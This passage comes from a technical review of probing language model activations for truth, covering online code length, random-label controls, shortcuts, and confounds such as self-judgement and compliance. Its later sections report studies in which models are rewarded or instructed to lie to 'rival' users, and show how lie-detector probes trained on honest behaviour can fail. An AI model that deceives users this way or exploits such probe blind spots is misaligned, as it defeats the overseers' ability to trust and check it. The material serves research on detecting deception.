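Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. Across seven tasks, probes sometimes had similar accuracy on the two networks, but the online code was always longer for the random one. For tagging on layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, and the codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, the codes were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. The variational code was also longer for the random network, with one exception on layer 2, where labels for whether two expressions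 refer to the same thing took 56.8 kilobits with trained weights and 54.3 with random ones.

This network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so the comparison measures only what training added in the layers above them. Even with random weights, those layers shortened the tagging code from 462 kilobits for the word vectors alone to 294 kilobits, by mixing in information about neighbouring words.

An untrained network can have a shorter code than a trained one. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how well BERT and related models compress the gender of people described in 396,347 short biographies. At some layer in each model, usually near the end, a copy with random weights compressed gender notably better than the trained network did. The trained network's compression then rose to its highest level in the final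 layer. Words such as "she" probably reveal gender in many biographies, and a random network may preserve individual words better than a trained one that represents other features by that layer. So when the wording reveals the label, an untrained network won't necessarily have a long code.

### The nearest result on truth

Nobody appears to have published a code length for truth labels. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used the online code for a related question, whether a model took its answer from a supplied text or from memory. They reported the code length in bits per label. Instead of activations, their classifier's input was a set of scores for how much each word had influenced the answer.

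In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) came closest to applying description length to truth itself. They trained linear probes on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to judge answers and claims from three datasets. Citing Voita and Titov, they also trained a variant with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Accuracy remained similar as they raised the penalty, except when the probes became extremely sparse.

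Up to a constant, such a penalty is the code length of the weights under a prior with a sharp peak at zero. The result therefore suggests that the probes needed few weights and that a code for them could be fairly short. But Liu and colleagues reported accuracy and sparsity, not bits, and correcting the probes' errors also takes bits. On BoolQ, a set of yes–no questions, the probes were right about 63% of the time. A probe with that accuracy and the same confidence in every answer needs about 0.95 bits per label, so it hardly compresses the labels even if encoding its weights takes no bits.

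### A worked example

The following figures are invented to show how an online code for truth would work. Suppose a dataset has 1,496 statements, half of them true. The uniform code costs 1,496 bits. Alice sends 16 labels this way, and she and Bob then train a linear probe each time the number of labels sent doubles, up to 1,024:

| Labels sent | Training labels | Loss, bits per label | Cost, bits |
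|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | none | 1 | 16.0 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 0.90 | 14.4 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 0.60 | 19.2 |
| 65–128 | 64 | 0.35 | 22.4 |
| 129–256 | 128 | 0.20 | 25.6 |
| 257–512 | 256 | 0.12 | 30.7 |
| 513–1,024 | 512 | 0.08 | 41.0 |
| 1,025–1,496 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 28.3 |
| All | | | 197.6 |

The code is 197.6 bits long, and the compression (the uniform length divided by the code length) is about 7.6. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define compression as the inverse of this ratio, which would give 0.13. The first 128 labels take up 72 bits, more than a third of the total, although they make up less than a tenth of the dataset.

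How many of the 197.6 bits count toward learning the probe depends on which loss one subtracts. If the final probe's loss on new statements is also 0.06, then errors account for 0.06 × 1,496, or about 90 bits, and learning the probe accounts for the other 108. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, instead subtract the final model's loss on its own training data. For a linear probe with 5,120 weights, this loss is close to zero, so nearly all 197.6 bits count toward learning the probe.

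Voita and Titov treated a difference of this kind as the number of bits needed to describe the model, without proving that it was. Yang and colleagues prove that when a model fits its training data almost perfectly, the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. This supports that interpretation of online codes for large linear probes. However, their experiments covered image classifiers, not probes, and the weights may need fewer bits than the bound.

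### What random labels cost

If a coin toss decides each label, no probe can save bits on average. Suppose a probe gives "true" a probability of q. The label is true half the time and false half the time, so the expected cost is

½ · (−log₂ q) + ½ · (−log₂(1 − q))

This is exactly one bit at q = 0.5 and more at any other value, such as 1.74 bits at q = 0.9. The 1,496 random labels therefore take 1,496 bits to encode if the probe stays at 0.5, and more if its predictions rely on patterns in the training labels. A probe that fits its training data perfectly will usually be too confident about the next block, so its code can be much longer than the uniform code.

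Random labels can be compressible by chance, but this is rare. A code can save k or more bits on at most a fraction 2^−k of all possible labellings, because there are too few short messages to cover more. Fewer than one in a million random labellings can save 20 bits. The truth labels in the example save 1,298, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Unlike a permutation test, this argument needs no shuffling, but Alice and Bob must agree on the layer and the penalty before she uses the labels. Alternatively, she can include her choice in the message. Naming one of 40 layers takes only 5.3 bits, so trying every layer doesn't undermine a saving of this size.

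Shuffling the labels of a balanced dataset leaves slightly less randomness than tossing a coin for each statement, because exactly half the statements are still labeled true. For 1,496 statements, a code could use this to save about 6 bits.

Random labels are more compressible when they are assigned by city. Suppose the dataset has two statements for each of 748 cities, in random order, and both statements have their city's random label. A perfect lookup uses one bit to encode a statement's label if the city is missing from its training data, and no bits otherwise. After training on t labels, it therefore uses 1 − t/1,495 bits on average for each new one. With the block boundaries in the table, the total is about 939 bits.

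The code for this control averages at least 939 bits with any language model and any probe, so a truth code of 197.6 bits would be shorter whichever model and probe were used. In tagging, common words recur hundreds of times, so the length of the control code shows how well a probe can memorise them, but in a truth dataset with two statements per city, the control code is long mainly because there are so many cities.

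### The case for a linear truth signal

Suppose a researcher measures four codes for the same balanced dataset and finds that the linear probe's code is short, an MLP's code is no shorter, and the codes for random labels and for an untrained network are long. The natural interpretation is that the trained model represents truth along a direction that a probe can find quickly. If the probe had to memorise the labels, the code for random labels would be nearly as short. If any encoding of the text by this architecture were enough, the untrained network's code would be just as short. If truth were spread over features that a probe had to combine, the MLP's code would be shorter than the linear probe's.

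The long codes support this argument less than they seem to. The random city labels require long codes by construction. As with learning curves, results from the untrained network are informative mainly for statements that a probe could judge from the text, such as number comparisons.

The short linear code is stronger evidence. In the example with a recalled country and a claimed country on separate axes, a linear probe cannot encode the labels in less than one bit each when the four combinations are equally frequent. If the linear code is much shorter than that, the activations must contain something beyond the two separate features, such as the result of comparing them.

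The MLP's code is harder to interpret. In the same example, an MLP has to find the directions of two features instead of one direction for truth. That may make its code somewhat longer than a linear code for a ready-made truth feature, but on a large dataset the extra length hardly matters. Description length therefore penalizes a probe for working out truth by itself, but doesn't rule out that it did so.

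An MLP can also have the shorter code for reasons unrelated to how the model represents truth. Code length depends on the probabilities a probe assigns, so even when the ranking is perfect, bits are added by a misplaced threshold like that of Aiersilan's linear probe on synthetic facts. Before comparing the two probes' codes, researchers should therefore calibrate both in the same way, using labels that Bob already has.

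Conversely, an MLP probe whose code is no shorter than the linear probe's may have had too little training data. Liu and colleagues' study of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J gives a reason to keep looking for nonlinear encoding. In four of six cases, averaging the linear probe's answer with the language model's own answer was more accurate than using the probe alone. They infer that the models must encode some information nonlinearly. This doesn't quite follow, because the gain may come from using a different activation. The model computes its own answer from the question alone, whereas the probe uses an activation recorded after a candidate answer.

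### What else changes the length

The variational code depends on the prior. *Pareto Probing* objects that one can always "hack" the prior to favour a particular probe. In an extreme case, Alice and Bob could agree on a prior concentrated around a truth direction from an earlier study. Describing the probe would then take almost no bits, while with a different prior the same probe could take hundreds. With the first prior, the code would measure how well the old direction works on the new statements, which is useful to know but doesn't answer the original question.

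The scale of the activations also affects the code length. If every activation is multiplied by 10, a probe can make exactly the same predictions with weights one-tenth the size. Under a normal prior centred on zero, the smaller size of the weights shortens the code, but the weights must also be specified more precisely, which lengthens it. Layers of a language model often differ in scale, so a researcher should rescale their activations before comparing their code lengths.

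The online code has no explicit prior, but the training method plays a similar role. After 16 statements, a linear probe with 5,120 weights fits its training labels perfectly, and without a penalty on large weights it may give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for every new statement. If it gives a correct label a probability of 0.001, that label adds about 10 bits to the code. A stronger penalty makes the predictions less extreme, which shortens this part of the code but may slow learning later. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* states in a note that this kind of compression depends on the learning algorithm and does not measure information in the representation.

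The order of the statements also affects the online code. If the first 32 statements are all about France, the early probes may learn something that fails on other countries. Voita and Titov's results hardly changed with the random seed, but they had about 950,000 labels. With 1,496 labels, the early blocks account for much more of the total, so one should average over several random orders. The code length also depends on the number of blocks. Sun and colleagues' formula retrains the classifier after every label, which usually gives a shorter code than doubling because each prediction uses all the labels available.

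### Shortcuts also compress

A property that merely correlates with truth can have a shorter code than truth itself. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the cost of relying on a given feature as the sum of a fixed part, the bits needed to learn the feature, and a part that grows with the number of examples N:

total cost = cost of the model + N · loss per label

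Suppose a shortcut, such as the length of a statement, takes 20 bits to learn and then uses 0.3 bits per label, while truth takes 110 bits to learn and uses 0.05 bits per label. On 200 statements, the shortcut uses 80 bits in total and truth uses 120, so the shortcut gives the shorter code. The totals are equal at 360 statements. On 1,496 statements, the shortcut uses 469 bits and truth uses 185.

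Marty and colleagues tested this prediction with images of handwritten digits, in which the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was an easy but less reliable clue. Neural networks relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was larger. Across many versions of this task and a related one, the correlation between the predicted and observed training set sizes at which networks switched features was 0.976.

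In the related task, the images contained both a digit and small watermarks, which predicted the label well but required the network to memorise many patterns. With a moderate amount of data the networks used the digit, but with more data they used the watermarks, which would be useless on images from another source. A large truth dataset can similarly make it worthwhile for a probe to learn the habits of whoever wrote the statements.

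Both tasks involve clues whose description length at some point distinguishes them from the real property. If a rival property has the same label as truth for every statement in the dataset, the two have the same description length per label, and no amount of such data can separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that validation on data like the training set does not detect this kind of confusion.

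### Accuracy and complexity as a frontier

*Pareto Probing* plots accuracy against complexity for many probes, which keeps the two measures separate. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues summarise the frontier by its hypervolume, roughly the area under it within fixed limits, but recommend always showing the frontier as well.

They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity works alone. Accuracy alone has the same problem as mutual information. If only simplicity counts, the best representation of words is a one-hot code, which gives each word its own coordinate and contains nothing else. Simple probes tagged words well from one-hot codes because a word's identity predicts most tags. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity.

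Pimentel and colleagues concluded that tagging was too easy. When they switched to predicting the whole grammatical structure of a sentence, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot codes. Predicting truth is closer to this harder task, because single words in a balanced dataset do not predict whether a statement is true.

Some measures of probe complexity need some adjustment for truth. One is the rank of the probe's weight matrix, which is always 1 for a linear truth probe because it has a single row of weights. Another, the nuclear norm, reduces to the length of the weight vector w. A probe that can be confident and accurate with a short w has a wide margin. A third measure is how accurately a probe fits shuffled labels in training. With 1,496 statements and 5,120 dimensions, an unpenalised linear probe and an MLP would both fit the shuffled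 labels perfectly, so the two probes would be equally complex by this measure.

Frontiers show trade-offs that a single code length hides, but researchers still have to choose a measure of complexity. The online code, by contrast, uses only the probabilities that a probe assigns, so researchers can compare probes of entirely different types without deciding how to count their weights.

### Description length and usable information

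Xu and colleagues define usable information as the reduction in average error that the best permitted probe achieves. This measure doesn't include the extra code length needed to learn that probe. As a dataset grows, that extra length per label shrinks towards zero. If training eventually finds the best permitted probe, the online code's saving per label approaches the usable information. In the worked example, the code saves 0.87 bits per label, while the usable information would be 0.94 bits if the loss never fell below 0.06.

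Usable information and description length can give different results for random tags. With enough examples of every word, a large MLP can learn each word's tag, so random tags can have high usable information. Description length also reflects how hard the tags are to learn, which is why the random tags on ELMo's layer 0 have the longer code despite the higher accuracy.

Another difference is that description length can favour a linear probe over an MLP, whereas usable information can at most produce a tie. Adding MLPs to the permitted probes can never reduce usable information, because the linear probes are still among them. But an MLP's code can be longer than a linear probe's if its flexibility makes it learn more slowly.

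Unlike code length, usable information does not depend on the order or number of statements, at least in principle. Suppose that a probe at one layer learns almost at once but never gets below 0.2 bits per label, while a probe at another layer adds 210 bits to the code while learning and then reaches 0.06 bits per label. On 1,496 statements, both codes are about 300 bits long. On 10,000, they are about 2,000 and 810 bits. Usable information is higher at the second layer for any number of statements, at 0.94 bits against 0.80, but it does not show that a probe needs more labels there. A study of truth would therefore have to report the loss for each block along with the total code length.

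## What a selective probe may still be reading

Controls with random labels compare a probe's performance on truth with its performance on meaningless labels. They can't rule out that the probe tracks another meaningful property that happens to coincide with truth in the training data. Let y be the truth label of each training statement and z its label for that other property, such as being probable text. If y = z for every statement, training a probe on y or on z is the same calculation and gives the same weights. Accuracy on held-out statements where y = z, selectivity, the learning curve and the code length are also the same, because they depend only on the activations and the labels. A linear probe could therefore do well on all these measures whichever property it detects, and shuffling the labels doesn't separate the two properties either.

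### A secret told to allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, a September 2026 study by Dylan Jayabahu, investigates this problem with a game. A prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
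| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer always have the same label, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained on these trials to detect the true bit is therefore equally a probe for the prescribed answer. The same problem applies to a lie detector trained only on honest behaviour.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Reversing every label exchanges the two groups that the AUROC compares, so with ties counted as half,

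AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

On rival trials, a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit must have an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs sum to 1 for any probe, so only an experiment can show whether a particular probe follows the true bit or the prescribed answer on these trials.

Jayabahu taught some models the game by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers, and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. Each prompt also assigned two random letters to 0 and 1, so that a probe could not succeed by predicting which letter the model would write. Linear probes used the activation just before the answer. One probe trained on ally trials only and another on both kinds, always with the true bit as the label. These were their AUROCs for the true bit on held-out rival trials, at the final layer:

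| Model | Rivals told a falsehood | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

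The probe trained on both kinds of trial ranked the rival trials perfectly, using the same activations on which the ally-trained probe scored 0.006. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The jointly trained probe was not just the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so a linear probe could not recover it if the activation held only those two features on separate axes.

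The last two rows show that an ally-trained probe can succeed despite perfect aliasing. These models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false, but the ally-trained probes still mostly followed the truth. Even in the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the final layer, it ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers, so whether the probe fails depends on both the model and the layer.

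Testing a probe on more ally trials cannot show which property it detects. In a simpler version of the game without letters, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals. He trained one probe on ally trials with a reference wording and applied it to the other fourteen wordings. He also trained a new probe for each of the fourteen. For one wording, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the reference probe scored 0.986 and the new probe scored 0.080.

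Over all fourteen wordings, the new probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 and the reference probe from 0.875 to 1.000. A researcher who retrains the probe for each prompt could therefore mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. Keeping the same probe is also risky. Jayabahu tested probes trained on both kinds of trial on a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit. They scored as low as 0.282, although new probes reached 1.000 on that version.

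The evidence comes from one game with one-character answers. In the main experiments the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a copy of the input that the model has carried forward. In another version, the model must infer the bit from the sizes of two queues and a rule for comparing them. Probes on an instructed Gemma model stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This counts against simple copying, but no model in that version deceived rivals reliably.

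The comparison was also unequal, because the probe trained on both kinds of trial had 700 examples and the ally-trained probe had about 350. More ally trials would probably not have helped, since the two labels agree on those too. But without a comparison at equal size, the results do not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Training on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have if nobody has yet caught the model lying.

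### Correct answers and endorsed answers

A rival property usually agrees with truth on most examples, but not all. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied one such property, the model's judgement of its own answer. Lu recorded activations at the end of each answer, then asked the model whether the answer was correct. The model endorses most correct answers, so a probe trained on correctness may learn to detect endorsement.

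For example, suppose correctness shifts an activation by +1 or −1 along one axis, self-judgement shifts it by +2 or −2 along another, and the model endorses 90% of its correct answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones. The correct answers then average (1, 1.6) and the wrong ones (−1, −1.6), so mass-mean probing gives the direction (2, 3.2). A correct answer that the model rejects lies at (1, −2) and scores −4.4, while a wrong answer that it endorses lies at (−1, 2) and scores +4.4. With a threshold of zero, the probe is 90% accurate, but its output matches the model's self-judgement instead of correctness whenever the two disagree.

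Lu tested this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and on questions about film actors. Lu trained directions on correctness labels in one subject and applied them to the conflict cases in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the directions tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

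Lu then calculated a separate direction for each property. For self-judgement, Lu took the mean difference between endorsed and rejected answers, first among correct answers and then among wrong ones, and averaged the two. Lu calculated the correctness direction in the same way, comparing correct with wrong answers separately among endorsed and rejected ones. On the conflict cases in the other subject, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than chance.

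Even within a subject, the correctness direction scored below chance in seven of eight cases. This should not happen if correctness and self-judgement lie along perpendicular directions, as in the example, because self-judgement would then not affect the score. The results suggest that the two directions overlap.

In all 16 comparisons, the gap between the two directions' AUROCs was larger than the gap produced by shuffled labels or random directions. These controls confirm that the directions carry a real signal, but only the conflict cases show that the signal that transfers is closer to self-judgement than to correctness. Lu used questions that a model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly, and kept only confident judgements, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use. They also don't rule out that a nonlinear probe, or one trained for a particular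 subject, could detect correctness itself.

### Probable, obedient and familiar text

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark also tested whether truth probes were reading how probable the text was. They used statements for which truth and probability disagree, such as negated translations, where truth and log probability correlate at −0.89. Their best probes passed, but the test covered only this one alternative to truth.

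Three years later, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, constructed tests for three rivals. For likelihood, the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer to the next question more probable than the right one. For persona belief, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. For compliance, the prompt asks for the answer in square brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" while the wrong one appears as "[11]". These were the AUROCs of three linear probes for correctness on Llama 3.3 70B:

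| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, with instructed falsehoods and a third topic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first probe was trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation statements, and its training balanced topics and negation as carefully as that of any probe described so far. It passed the likelihood test but nearly always preferred the wrong answer that followed the formatting instruction. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below chance on compliance, and the exception performed badly on most of the other tests.

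The plain statements contain no instructions, so the first probe cannot have learned compliance from its labels. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest the link comes from the language model. Developers train models to be honest, so a false statement breaks a rule, and the model may represent falsehood and disobedience in similar ways. If so, balancing the probe's training data by topic and wording is not enough to remove the link.

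The third probe was trained partly on questions that the model was instructed to answer falsely, so its perfect scores are unsurprising. It also scored 0.976 on answers by characters such as a flat-earther, none of which were in its training data, while the first probe scored 0.607. In that test, the true and false answers to each question followed the same description of the character.

A probe that passes all three tests may still be reading something other than truth. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" passed them almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the characters' answers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also applies truth probes to role-play, and concedes that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

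Familiar text raises a different problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, published in October 2025, Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed their word order, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words low probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

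New probes were trained on each version of the statements, so a low score could not come from a probe that had learned only from clean text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the linear and MLP probes both had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original true–false statements. Both did worse as perplexity rose, at nearly the same rate (standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46), so the MLP probe's greater flexibility did not make up for what the activations had lost.

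Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles its training text. Each alteration affects true and false statements alike, so this does not mean that the probes detect familiarity instead of truth. Part of the decline may have a simpler explanation. If a typo prevents the model from recognising a city's name, the model cannot retrieve the country, and the activation contains nothing to compare with the statement.

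Perplexity also does not explain every result, since translation lowered the MLP probe's AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation affected neither, which supports the view that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negation because of their training data. High selectivity on clean, uniform sentences therefore gives little assurance that a probe will work on the same facts in unusual wording.

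### Decodable information and information the model uses

Even if a probe passes every test that separates truth from the other properties it might be detecting, the model may not use that information when generating text. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark did this by adding a probe's direction to the activations of false translation statements and asking the model whether each statement was true. They scaled the direction so that, for the probe, the shift turned an average false statement into an average true one. Let D be the average probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect is

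effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that the shift changed nothing, and 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did the true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on plain and negated city statements, the effect was 0.85 for the mass-mean direction and 0.33 for logistic regression. Yet the two probes classified the translations about equally well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) likewise reports that, in every model it covers, the best direction for detecting truthfulness is not the best one for changing it.

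In the ally and rival game, the better probe's direction had less influence on the model's answers. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to an instructed model's activations at various strengths and counted how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. The share ranged from 37% to 52% for the probe trained on both kinds of trial, and from 16% to 93% for the one trained only on ally trials. Because the shift was the same on every trial, it may only have made the model favour one answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses either direction to represent truth.

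An effective intervention doesn't show what a direction represents, either. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean direction for probable text had an effect of 0.70 on false translations in LLaMA-2-13B, although probes for probable text were poor at classifying true and false statements in general. Truth and probability nearly coincide for these translations, so a shift towards "probable" could have much the same result as a shift towards "true". Researchers can test which of the two a probe detects on statements where they disagree, such as the negated translations, but they would have to intervene on those statements to show which one the model relies on.

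A probe's direction can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features with only a few active at once, to examine a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. The features most aligned with the probe and those that most affected the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

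Removing only the probe's own direction is a poor test of whether a model uses the information, because other directions may also hold it, as in Roger's experiments. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After he removed a probe's direction, new probes were nearly always as accurate as before. On two of the three tasks, the networks lost at most 5% of their above-chance accuracy, which might have suggested that they did not need the information.

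Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of network type and task, the networks now lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. In one run of the tenth combination, a new probe performed at chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task well. In that run, a linear probe had detected information that the network did not need at that layer, at least in linear form.
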